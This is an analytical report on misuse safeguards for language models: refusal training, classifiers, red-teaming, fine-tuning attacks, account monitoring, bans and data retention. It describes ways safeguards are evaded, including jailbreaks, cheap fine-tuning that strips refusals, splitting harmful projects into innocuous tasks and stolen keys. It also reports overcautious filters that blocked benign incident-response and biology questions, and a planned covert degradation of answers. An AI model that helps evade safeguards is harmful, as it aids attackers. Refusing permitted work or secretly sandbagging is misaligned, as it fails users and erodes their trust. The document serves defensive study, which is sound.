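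The models also differ in capability, though less than in refusals. CAISI rates GLM-5.2's cyber skills as level with those of Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. GLM-5.2 was clearly behind newer models, completing 21.4% of the possible steps on ExploitBench, compared with 38.1% for Claude Opus 4.8 with its filters off. For someone who can't get around the safeguards, the weaker model may still be more useful, because it completes some of the steps while the stronger model refuses the task.

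Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, again combined strong cyber skills with weak refusals. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, and that the same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, and Anthropic's safeguards include classifiers as well as refusal training. Still, the result is a reason not to read too much into GLM-5.2's resistance to public jailbreaks, because a model that resists a fixed list of known jailbreaks can still fail against people who adapt their approach.

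Keeping a model behind an API doesn't guarantee strong refusals. The research group FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two hosted models, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro (also reported by The Next Web). But their developers can retrain or patch the models for every user at once.

### Whether refusals hold novices back

Refusal rates on a list of questions don't measure how much refusals limit what a person can do. The person might rephrase the question, switch to another model or find the answer in a paper. To measure this, researchers would need to give similar groups of people the same model with and without refusals, and compare what they achieve.

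Anthropic ran a trial close to this design in 2024. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), a review of trials of AI help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, lists it as a three-group study of 30 experts. The trial used both the ordinary and helpful-only versions of Claude 3 and found no significant uplift. If AI didn't measurably help the participants, the trial couldn't show how much help the refusals took away. With about ten people in each group, it could have detected only a very large difference.

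A larger study gives the most direct evidence on novices, although it measured refusals only indirectly. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave beginners difficult computer-based biology problems. Some participants had only the internet, and others also had several AI models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through the study, Claude Opus 4. Access to AI raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. Among participants with AI, 89.6% gave no sign of difficulty getting past safeguards, and the researchers conclude that current safeguards do little to reduce dangerous use in realistic situations.

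The 89.6% figure is weaker evidence than it seems. It comes from comments that participants wrote after each task, which a language model then sorted into categories. The form had a question about when the AI had been unhelpful, misleading or frustrating, but none about refusals. Someone who met a refusal, switched models and carried on might not have mentioned it. The study's "LLM refusal" category also includes about a quarter of participants with AI and 22% of those without it, so it can't be counting only blocked requests. The problems also came from benchmarks of laboratory knowledge, and a developer's policy may allow its model to answer them.

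One task in the study, a long virology design problem, provoked many refusals. When Zhang and colleagues ran four models on it without human partners, two refused most or all of the prompts. The task was also the only one of the eight benchmarks on which AI gave the novices no clear advantage. The researchers think the main reason was that they had given every participant the key scientific paper, which left less for the AI to add. They had also accidentally left a required section out of the instructions to participants. The novices could choose among several models, so a refusal from one didn't have to stop them.

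*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory trial that compared novices with and without AI, 153 in all. The trial didn't compare models that refuse with models that don't, so it can't settle what difference refusals make.

Zhang and colleagues also suggest replacing some refusals with plausible but wrong answers. Attackers who get a refusal learn that they have hit a safeguard and should try elsewhere, whereas a false answer might waste weeks of their time. But the model still can't identify who is asking. If it misclassified a hospital scientist as an attacker, the scientist would get false information with no warning, which is worse for them than a refusal.

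### How fine-tuning undoes refusals

Fine-tuning works much like the training that produced the refusals. A customer supplies examples of requests and answers, and fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights until it tends to produce similar answers. Businesses use this to give a model a house style, a specialised vocabulary or a reliable format. But if the examples show the model complying with harmful requests, fine-tuning trains it to answer requests that it was previously trained to refuse.

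In research published in 2023 and 2024, several teams found that fine-tuning could easily undo a model's refusal training. Gomes describes an experiment in which Qi and colleagues broke the refusals of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a hosted model, by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples through OpenAI's service for less than $0.20. The same approach worked on Meta's open-weight Llama 2. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, list further results from the period. One team removed the safety training from the largest Llama 2 chat model for under $200 of computing, another removed safety training with roughly a hundred examples, and another removed the protections from a closed model through its fine-tuning API.

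The attackers in Clymer and colleagues' safety case can have almost $30,000 to spend, so they could afford these prices. They would also need only one successful fine-tuning run, just as they would need to find a universal jailbreak only once.

Qi and colleagues also found that harmless data can weaken refusals. A likely reason is that ordinary business data contains no refusals. When an insurer trains a model on thousands of helpful replies to customers, each small adjustment to the model favours doing what the user asks. The insurer may never notice that refusals have weakened, because its staff have no reason to ask the model about weapons.

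GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 are now several generations old, and results on them don't establish how easily someone could do the same through a particular company's service today. The underlying fragility has lasted, however. AISI's finding about a few dozen examples dates from 2025, and in 2026 the institute still described refusal training as often easily reversible by anyone with the weights. It reported that safeguards had barely impeded its tests of recent open-weight models. (Tools for stripping refusals from downloaded weights and training meant to resist such tampering raise separate questions.)

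Hosted models have the same vulnerability if their provider sells fine-tuning, which Gomes says most commercial providers do. European rules put little pressure on customers who fine-tune models. Under guidelines the European Commission issued in July 2025, someone who modifies a general-purpose model takes on a provider's legal duties only if the modification is significant. Gomes points out that removing refusals takes too little computing to reach any such threshold.

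A model fine-tuned through a hosted service stays on the provider's servers, so the provider can detect an attack through its fine-tuning API and withdraw access to the tuned model, as Toh and Jain note. The provider can do neither once someone has fine-tuned a downloaded copy.

### What a provider can do about fine-tuning

The simplest policy is to offer no fine-tuning. This prevents its misuse on the provider's own servers, but also denies it to every customer with an ordinary use for it. Some customers can instead put instructions and examples into each request, though they pay to process the extra text every time and may get less consistent results. Others will leave. Gomes argues that restrictions without a supervised alternative push people towards tools that nobody monitors. If a company moves to an open-weight model to get fine-tuning, the original provider's safeguards no longer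 cover its data and users. The argument is strongest for ordinary businesses. Keeping a highly capable model away from a would-be attacker still reduces risk if the freely available alternatives are weaker.

A provider that offers fine-tuning can screen the training data and reject harmful examples. This should stop crude attempts like the ten-example attack. It can't prevent accidental damage to refusal training, because the insurer's data contains nothing harmful. A careful attacker may also look for examples that each appear innocent. Screening is hardest on customers whose legitimate data looks bad, such as a company training a model to recognise abuse or a security firm with a library of malicious code. It also requires the provider to inspect data that may be confidential, which some hospitals and law firms could not allow.

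Testing the tuned model avoids the problem of innocent-looking data because it checks the model's answers rather than the training data. The provider gives the model a standard set of harmful requests before and after tuning and compares the answers. If, for example, the original refuses 980 out of 1,000 and the tuned version refuses 700, the provider can withhold the tuned version whether or not the customer meant to weaken its refusals. Every tuned version needs its own test, since a good result for the original is weak evidence about versions tuned from it. Toh and Jain make this point about open-weight models, but it applies equally to a hosted model that customers have altered.

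Testing causes delay and added expense for legitimate customers, and sometimes a rejection they don't understand. The insurer in the example would have to fix its model, perhaps by mixing refusals into its training data, even though it had done nothing wrong. The provider could add refusals to customers' training data automatically, but their models might then refuse requests that matter in their work. Testing also provides limited security, because a test covers only the requests in it. A determined customer could try to produce a model that behaves well under test conditions and badly elsewhere.

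Limiting fine-tuning to vetted customers gives the provider some information about who is asking, which the model lacks. This discourages deliberate abuse, since the provider knows whom to hold responsible. Large companies can handle the paperwork, but students, small firms and independent researchers may find it slow or impossible, even though their plans are no more dangerous. Vetting doesn't prevent accidents, because a respectable customer can weaken a model's refusals without meaning to. A provider that relies on vetting therefore still needs to test the models its customers fine-tune.

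Keeping separate filters running on the tuned model covers both cases. A filter has its own weights, which the customer's training doesn't change, so it can still block dangerous requests and answers after the model stops refusing. Filters hinder specialists most. A toxicology laboratory might fine-tune a model because the standard version is too cautious about poisons, then find that the filter blocks the same questions. The provider can lift the filter for that laboratory after verifying its identity, but if the tuned model no longer refuses dangerous requests, the laboratory's account then gives access to a model with very little protection.

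## Classifiers that screen requests and answers

A classifier flags or blocks harmful requests and answers. It is either a separate AI system or a detector that reads the main model's internal state. It can stop an exchange even when the main model would have complied, and the developer can retrain the classifier without changing the main model.

On a hosted model, the first check scores a request before the model begins to answer. If the score is below a threshold, the model starts writing, and a second check scores the answer a few words at a time and can cut off a harmful answer partway through. When a score crosses the threshold, the provider can refuse, log the exchange for investigators, hand the request to a weaker model, or do several of these. These checks run on the provider's servers, so someone who downloads a model's weights gets them only by choosing to install them.

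### Training on written rules

Developers have few real examples of people seeking help with weapons, so Anthropic uses a language model to write training examples for its classifiers. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), its researchers start with a "constitution", a list of rules about which content to allow. The rules allow recipes for mustard, for example, but not for mustard gas. Claude then writes many requests and answers that the rules allow and many that they forbid. The researchers translate some of these and rewrite others in the style of known jailbreaks. They also add ordinary harmless requests from a contractor to reduce false alarms. If a rule proves too loose or too strict, they can rewrite it, generate new examples and retrain the classifier.

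Anthropic tested its first classifier system on 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak prompts. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone, 86% of them succeeded. With one classifier screening requests and another screening answers, 4.4% succeeded. The classifiers increased the computing required by 23.7% and the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. The rise in refusals, about 19 conversations in the sample of 5,000, was not statistically significant.

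The prompts included many of the most effective attacks then known, so 86% overstates how often a typical jailbreak worked. To test the approach against people, who can adapt, Anthropic had also offered up to $15,000 to anyone who could get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions with a single jailbreak. None of the 183 participants succeeded in more than 3,000 hours of trying, but they were attacking a prototype that refused too many harmless requests to be practical. In February 2025, the company put a protected model online for a week and challenged the public to break it. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

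### Screening whole exchanges cheaply

Classifiers that score requests and answers separately can miss harmful exchanges, because an answer can look harmless when read without the question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an exchange classifier that catches many of these exchanges by scoring each part of the answer together with the conversation that led to it.

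To compare designs, the researchers asked red-teamers to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it produced answers to at least six of the questions, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's. Red-teamers found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the older design and two in 226,000 queries to the exchange classifier, which cost 50% more to run.

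The researchers then reduced the computation required by splitting the work into two stages. A small classifier screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a larger classifier, which makes the decision. Many false alarms are acceptable in the first stage because they only lead to a check by the larger classifier.

In the final version, the first stage is a probe. As a language model processes each token (a word or part of a word), it produces activations, long lists of numbers that it uses to work out what comes next. The probe turns these numbers into a probability of harm:

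$$p_t = \sigma(W^\top \psi_t + b)$$

Here $\psi_t$ denotes the activations at token $t$. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight from $W$, adds the results and a constant $b$, and uses the function $\sigma$ to convert the total into a number between 0 and 1. The model already computes the activations, so the probe adds almost no computation. The researchers estimate that a probe on Google's Gemma 3 27B would need about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

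A probe is hard to train because each label covers a whole exchange, and many harmful exchanges begin innocently. A probe trained to score every token of a harmful exchange as harmful would learn to flag innocent openings. The researchers therefore give most weight in training to the tokens that the probe scores as most likely to be harmful. They also average its scores over 16 tokens at a time, so that one odd word doesn't trigger a flag.

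When the probe passes an exchange to the larger classifier, the system combines their scores, weighting the probe's at 55% and the larger classifier's at 45%. Combining them works well because the two make different mistakes. On recorded jailbreak attempts, the larger classifier's scores matched the probe's less closely than they matched those of a second external classifier.

Cunningham and colleagues ran the final system on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without letting it block anyone. Out of every 100,000 queries, the probe escalated about 5,500 and the full system flagged 50. If every query the probe escalated had been refused, users would have seen about 110 times as many refusals as with the full system.

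| Design | Computing cost relative to the older design | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 red-team queries | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on requests and answers | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 28% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with a probe | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system needs roughly 1% extra computing, compared with 23.7% for the original. This is the most solid of the improvements. The new design explains less of the fall in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%, than it appears to, because the researchers' own rebuild of the older design refused only 0.073%.

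The evidence on security is encouraging but based on very few discovered vulnerabilities. Red-teamers found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak in the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts. At the older design's rate, they would have found between three and four high-risk vulnerabilities in the same number of attempts, so luck could account for part of the difference.

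### Fable 5's fallback to a weaker model

Claude Fable 5, a much more capable model, also uses this design. SC Media describes the same two stages in the model's cyber safeguards, a probe followed by a classifier. Anthropic trained the classifier partly on attacks from automated red-teamers. When the system detects a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user gets a notice. The same happens with suspected distillation, in which someone trains another model on Fable 5's outputs. Anthropic included distillation because the resulting model could reach the market with Fable 5's abilities but without its safeguards.

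Handing a flagged request to a weaker model makes a false alarm less harmful, since a student with an innocent chemistry question still gets a good answer. But the weaker model must be safe enough to answer, and it has its own safeguards. In one set of cyberattack tests, Anthropic blocked flagged requests instead of handing them over, and Fable 5 made no progress, though nobody was trying to evade the safeguards.

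In early data, the fallback triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. This figure isn't directly comparable to the earlier system's 0.05% refusal rate, because one session can contain hundreds of requests, any of which may trigger the fallback. Fable 5's classifiers are also much broader. Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, but at Fable 5's launch it sent nearly all biology requests to the weaker model.

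Anthropic gave two reasons for the change. Well-resourced groups might seek help with dangerous research without mentioning weapons, and the model had become good enough at real laboratory science to help them. In one test, Anthropic's new models predicted how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. They did better than specialised protein models, without being trained for the task. Gene therapy researchers need this skill, but it might also help someone design a dangerous virus.

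The filters were crude at launch. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered the switch, but no longer did a day or two later.

Anthropic first planned to hide a further safeguard from users. Fable 5 would have given deliberately weakened answers to requests aimed at developing rival language models. The system card, quoted in Willison (2026), gives the share of traffic affected as about 0.03%. Researchers objected that they could no longer trust their measurements of the model, and within days Anthropic switched to visibly handing such requests over to Opus 4.8. In its apology, reproduced in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* by the blogger thezvi, Anthropic said that users can work around a safeguard more easily when they can see it, so it expected to need a broader filter that would catch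 more harmless requests.

### What hours of red-teaming can establish

Before launch, Anthropic paid outsiders to look for jailbreaks in Fable 5, and in over 1,000 hours they found no universal one. If discoveries occur at random at a constant rate, finding none in 1,000 hours is reasonable evidence (at the usual 95% level) that the rate is below about one in 333 hours. A thousand attackers who each spent ten hours could still expect to find up to 30 universal jailbreaks, and one would be enough for all of them if its finder shared it.

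The assumption of a constant rate is also wrong, because skill matters more than time. The UK AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 in a brief first round of testing. Earlier, participants in the paid programme sent 569,000 queries to the two-stage system that Cunningham and colleagues tested before adding the probe, and never found a jailbreak that worked on all eight questions. Experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks of that system, with substantial effort and automated tools. A total of red-team hours therefore means little unless the reader also knows who did the testing and what tools they had.

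Red-team results can also make a system look weaker than it is in use. In the 2025 public challenge, participants learned immediately from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker would have to find out in a laboratory. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. In normal use, it could have investigated people who repeatedly triggered the classifiers and patched the weaknesses those people found.

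Jailbreaks that get past a classifier can also make the model's answers less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues tried two jailbreaks on Claude Opus 4 and measured its accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. One cut its score from 74% to 32%, the other to 49%. This loss of accuracy adds protection, but the difference between the two scores suggests that attackers could find jailbreaks that reduce accuracy less.

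The time to a first success is more informative than the total testing time without one, because evaluators can use it directly to estimate how much effort evasion takes. The one high-risk vulnerability in the final version of Constitutional Classifiers++ took 30 hours to find. Clymer and colleagues' safety case concerns attackers who spend more than two weeks on an attempt, and 30 hours of work would not deter many of them. The vulnerability would have given them answers to most, but not all, of the eight questions.

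A classifier can score only the exchanges that pass through it, so it cannot detect an attacker's work with other companies' models. Tests of Fable 5.1, a successor that Anthropic released in September 2026, showed this limit. Anthropic had the company Trajectory Labs spend about 74 hours trying to reproduce attacks on publicly known software flaws. The testers never got a complete working attack from Fable 5.1 alone, but in four sessions they got one by also using a less capable model, which supplied the critical steps. Anthropic expects that weaker models could have managed about as much on their own, which would make the added risk small.

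### The safety margin

Every classifier needs a threshold, and moving it trades blocking harmless requests against missing dangerous ones. Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it deliberately blocks some requests it believes are probably harmless. It calls this band of requests the safety margin, and made it much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. With this margin, a dangerous request that scores slightly too low is still blocked.

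Anthropic sorts cybersecurity work into four categories to decide where the line should fall:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment at Fable 5's relaunch |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (authorised break-in attempts), building working attacks | Block until the company can check who is asking |
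| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other available models can also find | Allow many, block a large fraction as safety margin |
| Benign | Debugging, installing patches, analysing logs, responding to incidents | Allow, apart from false alarms |

The margin is meant to absorb small failures. Soon after launch, researchers at Amazon found a way past the safeguards and got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an attack. The US government responded to the report by imposing export controls, which led Anthropic to suspend the model for nearly three weeks. Anthropic argues that the jailbreak reached only into the margin. Less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8, found the same flaws, and all eight that the company tried could write the demonstration. This is a good argument about that particular output, but it doesn't show that the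 margin would contain every jailbreak, since a technique that fools the classifier completely could also get dangerous requests through.

Anthropic responded to the reported technique with a new classifier that blocks it in over 99% of cases but also interrupts harmless coding and debugging more often.

The burden of these interruptions falls mostly on harmless users, who far outnumber attackers. Suppose a model handles a million sessions a week, 100 of which involve serious attempts at misuse, and the classifiers interrupt 40,000. Even if they caught all 100 attempts, only one interruption in 400 would involve an attacker. The classifiers may still be worth having if the harm they prevent is catastrophic, but the 39,900 other interrupted sessions count against them.

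The dispute over Amazon's report also led Anthropic to draft a severity scale for jailbreaks with several partner companies. It rates how much a jailbreak adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of task it works on, how much effort it takes to use and how easily others could discover it. If the first rating is zero, the rest don't count. A jailbreak that revealed the Log4Shell flaw in 2021, before anyone knew of it, would have rated as serious, but the same output would rate zero now because every security scanner detects the flaw.

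### When the filter blocks defenders

During the July 2026 break-in, Hugging Face's investigators used hosted Anthropic models to investigate the attack. Fortune (2026) reports that Hugging Face later identified the models as Opus and Fable, which had "refused a large part of that work". According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, the guardrails misclassified attempts to reverse-engineer the attack as an attempt to carry one out. The intruder turned out to be a combination of OpenAI models.

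Anthropic classes log analysis, incident response and malware reverse-engineering as benign, so the blocks were mistakes by its own standards, and they affected people in the middle of an emergency. Opus, a weaker model, also refused the work. A fallback reduces the harm from a false alarm only when the second model accepts the request.

Hugging Face could run an open-weight model itself instead. A hospital or small business with intruders in its network might lack both the staff and the computers to do that. Diana Kelley, head of security at Noma Security, said in SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* that the problem was the lack of a verified route for incident responders, not the guardrails themselves. Lowering the threshold for everyone would help the next such investigator, but it would also help anyone who could pass for one.

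### Narrower rules in later versions

Anthropic has since narrowed both sets of rules. In August 2026 it rewrote the biology constitution with advice from outside experts, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), this cut biology-related handovers by about 85%, mostly on everyday questions about symptoms, test results and schoolwork. Flagged biology requests now go to the newer Claude Opus 5. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still trigger the handover, so professional researchers gained much less than patients and students. It is hard to tell their work from misuse by its content. The blood-pressure drug captopril, for example, came from research on the toxic parts of snake venom.

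In July, Anthropic's Opus 5 took over Fable 5's safeguards, except that its cyber rules allow it to look for flaws in source code, the human-readable form of a program. Fable 5.1 later got the same permission. *Made with Fable 5.1* says users of Anthropic's programming tool will have about 60% fewer interruptions per session from the cyber safeguards than with Fable 5. Part of that drop comes from allowing searches for flaws in source code, which Fable 5's safeguards had often blocked, so the figure doesn't measure how much better the classifier has become at telling harmless requests from harmful ones.

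Some evidence suggests that the narrower rules did not weaken protection elsewhere. Fable 5.1's classifiers flagged every example in Anthropic's test set of harmful cyber requests, and an automated attacker did about as well against Fable 5.1 as against Fable 5. Anthropic kept a wide safety margin because the underlying model had become better at cyberattacks, and Fable 5.1 still interrupts defensive work more often than Opus 5.

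Fable 5.1 continues to block searches for flaws in compiled programs, the machine-readable form in which companies usually sell software. Defenders normally have the source code of their own products, while attackers often have only the compiled version, so the file type is a rough clue to whether a user is defending or attacking. The clue is misleading when a company wants to check a supplier's program before installing it.

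## Monitoring accounts, banning users and withdrawing a model

Refusal training and classifiers mostly act on a conversation as it happens. The provider of a hosted model can also study what an account has done over days or weeks, ban its user, and withdraw the model from everyone if the other safeguards fail.

Some misuse is very hard to detect from a single conversation. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of one request, hoping that one will get through. Each might look like an oddly worded question, but hundreds from the same account are unlikely to be innocent.

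Other attackers divide a harmful project into harmless-looking pieces. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, describes an Iranian operator who built spyware and fake login pages to use against people in Iran. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests. It refused less consistently when the operator broke the work into ordinary web-development tasks and spread them over several sessions. The operator also used free accounts registered to 16 one-person organisations, so an investigator had to connect the accounts to understand the project.

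Sometimes no part of the conversation is suspicious. A Chinese app studio used Claude to run more than 4,700 invented dating profiles, through which it messaged at least 25,000 people in two weeks. Each chat looked like ordinary role play, but the studio advertised its service as fully human and charged users to keep messaging.

### Bans and reports to the police

Monitoring reduces risk only if the developer acts on what it finds. In the system that Clymer and colleagues describe, the developer temporarily suspends an account after repeated suspicious requests. If the requests continue, it warns the user and then bans the account. In the worst cases, a human reviews the record and reports the user to the authorities.

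Deciding whether to involve the police is difficult because violent talk is far more common than violence. According to a lawsuit described in OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026), OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT account in June 2025 for "gun violence activity and planning". Staff reviewed the account and banned it. OpenAI later wrote to a Canadian minister that it had not told the police because it saw no credible and imminent planning, its threshold for a report. On February 10, 2026, the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself.

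The Tumbler Ridge shooter got around her ChatGPT ban by using a second account. CFJC Today's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026) reports that OpenAI discovered the second account only after the police released her name. DW reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has since apologised for not alerting the police.

In this case, monitoring detected the user eight months before the attack, but the ban didn't keep them off ChatGPT. Nobody can know whether a report to the police would have prevented the killings. A lower threshold for reporting would have given the police a chance to intervene, but it would also send them the names of many people who were writing fiction or venting anger.

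### What a ban costs an attacker

Each ban makes evading safeguards harder by roughly the time or money it takes to get another account. In the earlier example, five bans at ten hours each raised a red-teamer's total from 40 hours to 90. If a new account took ten minutes to open, the same five bans would add less than an hour.

Organised groups can replace banned accounts very cheaply. Anthropic reports that operators affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba used nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers for distillation, relying on disposable email addresses and virtual payment cards. When Anthropic banned these accounts, the operators quickly moved their traffic to a second pool. The bans may have made the campaign more expensive, but they didn't stop it. Anthropic counted more than 151 million exchanges in the campaign between May and July 2026.

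Attackers can also steal access from legitimate customers. Software connects to a hosted model with an API key, a secret code tied to a paying account. Criminals linked to the ShinyHunters extortion group used one stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign against European political parties and media using only stolen keys, switching between them so that the traffic blended in with the owners' own.

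Identity checks at sign-up make new accounts harder to open, but they don't stop someone who steals a key from a customer who has already passed them. Monitoring may still reveal the theft, for instance if a retailer's account suddenly starts scanning other companies' networks. The provider then has to cut off the key, which also interrupts the retailer's access.

### Keeping conversations for 30 days

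A provider can search for patterns only in records it has kept. Many businesses had zero data retention agreements, under which the provider deletes their prompts and the model's answers after processing. When Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it excluded both models from these agreements and required all business customers using them to let it keep their data for 30 days. Consumers saw no change, because Anthropic already kept their conversations. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists the models under this policy, which by November 2026 included Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2.

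The stored data helps Anthropic find new jailbreaks and attacks that span many requests. It also helps the company identify false alarms, which could eventually mean fewer interruptions for harmless users. Anthropic says it won't train models on the data. By default, none of its staff can read stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can read them in limited circumstances, such as after an automated flag, and a log they cannot alter records each access. Anthropic automatically deletes the data after 30 days unless there is a safety investigation or a legal duty to keep it.

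These controls reduce the privacy risk but don't remove it. A bank's prompts may contain client records, and a law firm's may contain privileged documents. Even if nobody at Anthropic reads them, keeping them creates another copy that someone could steal or a court could demand. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that banks, healthcare providers and law firms had been unable to adopt the models, and that Microsoft restricted their use internally.

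In August 2026, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* previewed an alternative in which automated systems look for patterns across a customer's related interactions. The content stays on infrastructure the customer controls or is encrypted with keys that OpenAI doesn't hold. OpenAI learns only the type and severity of suspicious activity, and uses this to decide whether to act. It may find some cases hard to judge, since it can see the underlying conversations only if the customer shares them.

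Anthropic followed in September with a similar system. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, the records can stay in the customer's own cloud account, and automated monitoring sends warnings to the customer's staff, with no review by Anthropic employees required. During the staged rollout, eligible customers can temporarily use the Fable models with zero retention. The 30-day rule remains the default for everyone else, and the classifiers still screen all traffic.

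Sending warnings to the customer makes sense when the customer is the victim, as with a stolen key or a rogue employee. It is much less useful when the customer is responsible for the misuse or profits from it. In the same month, Anthropic's threat report described a platform that had used a zero-retention service to hide its users' virology work, and called data retention necessary for identifying misuse in advanced biology. Anthropic can limit the danger by choosing carefully who is eligible and by withdrawing the arrangement after abuse, but it must find out about the abuse some other way.

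Thirty days is also short compared with some projects. The safety case by Clymer and colleagues concerns attempts that may take months. A 30-day window covers only the latest part of such an attempt, unless something has already prompted an investigation.

### Cases that could support biological weapons

The threat report includes five cases of biological research that could support weapons development. Anthropic believes it is the first company to publish evidence of this kind about its own platform. It withheld the names of the institutions and countries and doesn't allege that the scientists intended harm. Some of the work had plausible medical uses. Anthropic was concerned by the combination of the subject, links to state or military institutions, and efforts to hide who was using the model.

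| Research | What the safeguards did | What Anthropic found |
|---|---|---|
| Grant application to alter the chikungunya virus | Blocked every exchange about the application | A platform giving dozens of life scientists covert access to AI models |
| Adaptation of bird flu to mammals | Kept the researcher on Anthropic's weakest models | Several weeks of work and thousands of messages |
| Grant application on poxviruses and the immune system | Let the work through | A complete draft that Claude Opus 5 had helped write in about an hour, on an account resold to over a dozen customers |
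| Catalogue and redesign of venom toxins | Mostly let the work through | A state-supported programme with a stated medical purpose |
| Redesign of other toxins | Mostly let the work through | Progress reports that deliberately obscured which toxin and viral proteins were involved |

The chikungunya case shows how account monitoring can build on a classifier. The classifier had already blocked the application, and a system that only screened messages would have stopped there. Anthropic investigated further because the work was to take place at a military research institute, and the investigation led it to the platform. Anthropic banned the associated accounts in May 2026 and worked with partners to take down the relays that disguised the traffic's origin.

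Anthropic's bans seem to have interrupted the operator only briefly. The operator returned within days, and within weeks was developing the platform through consumer subscriptions under new identities. The platform now sent biology questions to other companies' more permissive models. Claude helped write much of the code for this, because the operator presented it as a fix for excessive refusals.

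The bird flu case is more encouraging. Anthropic estimates that the researcher got mostly clerical help with data analysis and study design, and much less help than a stronger model could have given. The classifiers therefore reduced the harm, even though Anthropic took weeks to discover the work.

In the two toxin cases, the classifier mostly allowed the requests because Anthropic had designed it to stop novices from making known weapons. It didn't cover research on new compounds that might become painkillers or poisons. Anthropic banned these users for getting around its regional restrictions, so it didn't need to prove what they meant to do with the toxins. The company concludes that it can safely offer its most advanced biological capabilities only to vetted users.

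### Late detection and undetected use

Providers often detect misuse too late to undo the help that a model has given. Anthropic found a group in Yemen that used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. The group had already test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and had built simulation tools that would work without Claude. An affiliate of the criminal group ShinyHunters went from first access to bulk theft of a software company's data within hours, and a ban after such a theft can protect only later victims.

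The report can't show how much misuse Anthropic missed. The company selected its most notable cases from those it detected, so their number is a poor guide to the total. It also searched 30 days of activity associated with adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. This search is a better guide to frequency, but only among users whom Anthropic could connect to those institutions. A rise in such numbers could come from more misuse or better detection.

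Anthropic found no misuse of its Fable or Mythos models apart from one case of distillation. This is consistent with strong safeguards, but Fable 5 was available for only about two months of the period. Someone skilled enough to get dangerous answers past the classifiers might also avoid the flags that prompt an investigation. Anthropic also cannot see what the virologists asked other companies' models. CBS News points out that the discoveries were possible partly because Claude runs on a closed system, and that a company can see far less of how people use models on their own hardware.

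### How quickly a provider must respond

If a provider learns that attackers have broken its safeguards, it can repair them, restrict access or withdraw the model. Clymer and colleagues give their hypothetical developer a "grace period" of one month to do this, and use a simulation to check whether that is fast enough.

In the simulation, novices begin their attempts at random times while a protected assistant is in use. At a chosen moment, a universal jailbreak appears and the assistant then behaves as if it had no safeguards. Risk rises, but with the example settings it takes three months to cross the developer's threshold, so a developer who restricts access within one month would act in time.

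The delay exists because a jailbreak speeds up attackers' progress but doesn't let them succeed instantly. In the earlier worked example, safeguards double the time an attack takes, and the chance of success with the bare assistant reaches 1% after 90 days. After 60 days with the protected assistant, an attacker has made only 30 days' worth of progress. If the safeguards then collapse and the attacker continues for another 30 days, the chance of success reaches 0.67%, compared with 0.5% if the safeguards had held.

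The three months start when a jailbreak appears, even if the developer hasn't noticed it, so a developer who needs a month to respond has two months to notice the problem. This is why Clymer and colleagues want red-teamers to keep working after release and to search social media and black markets for new jailbreaks. If an attacker finds a jailbreak and keeps it private, much of that time could still pass before the developer notices.

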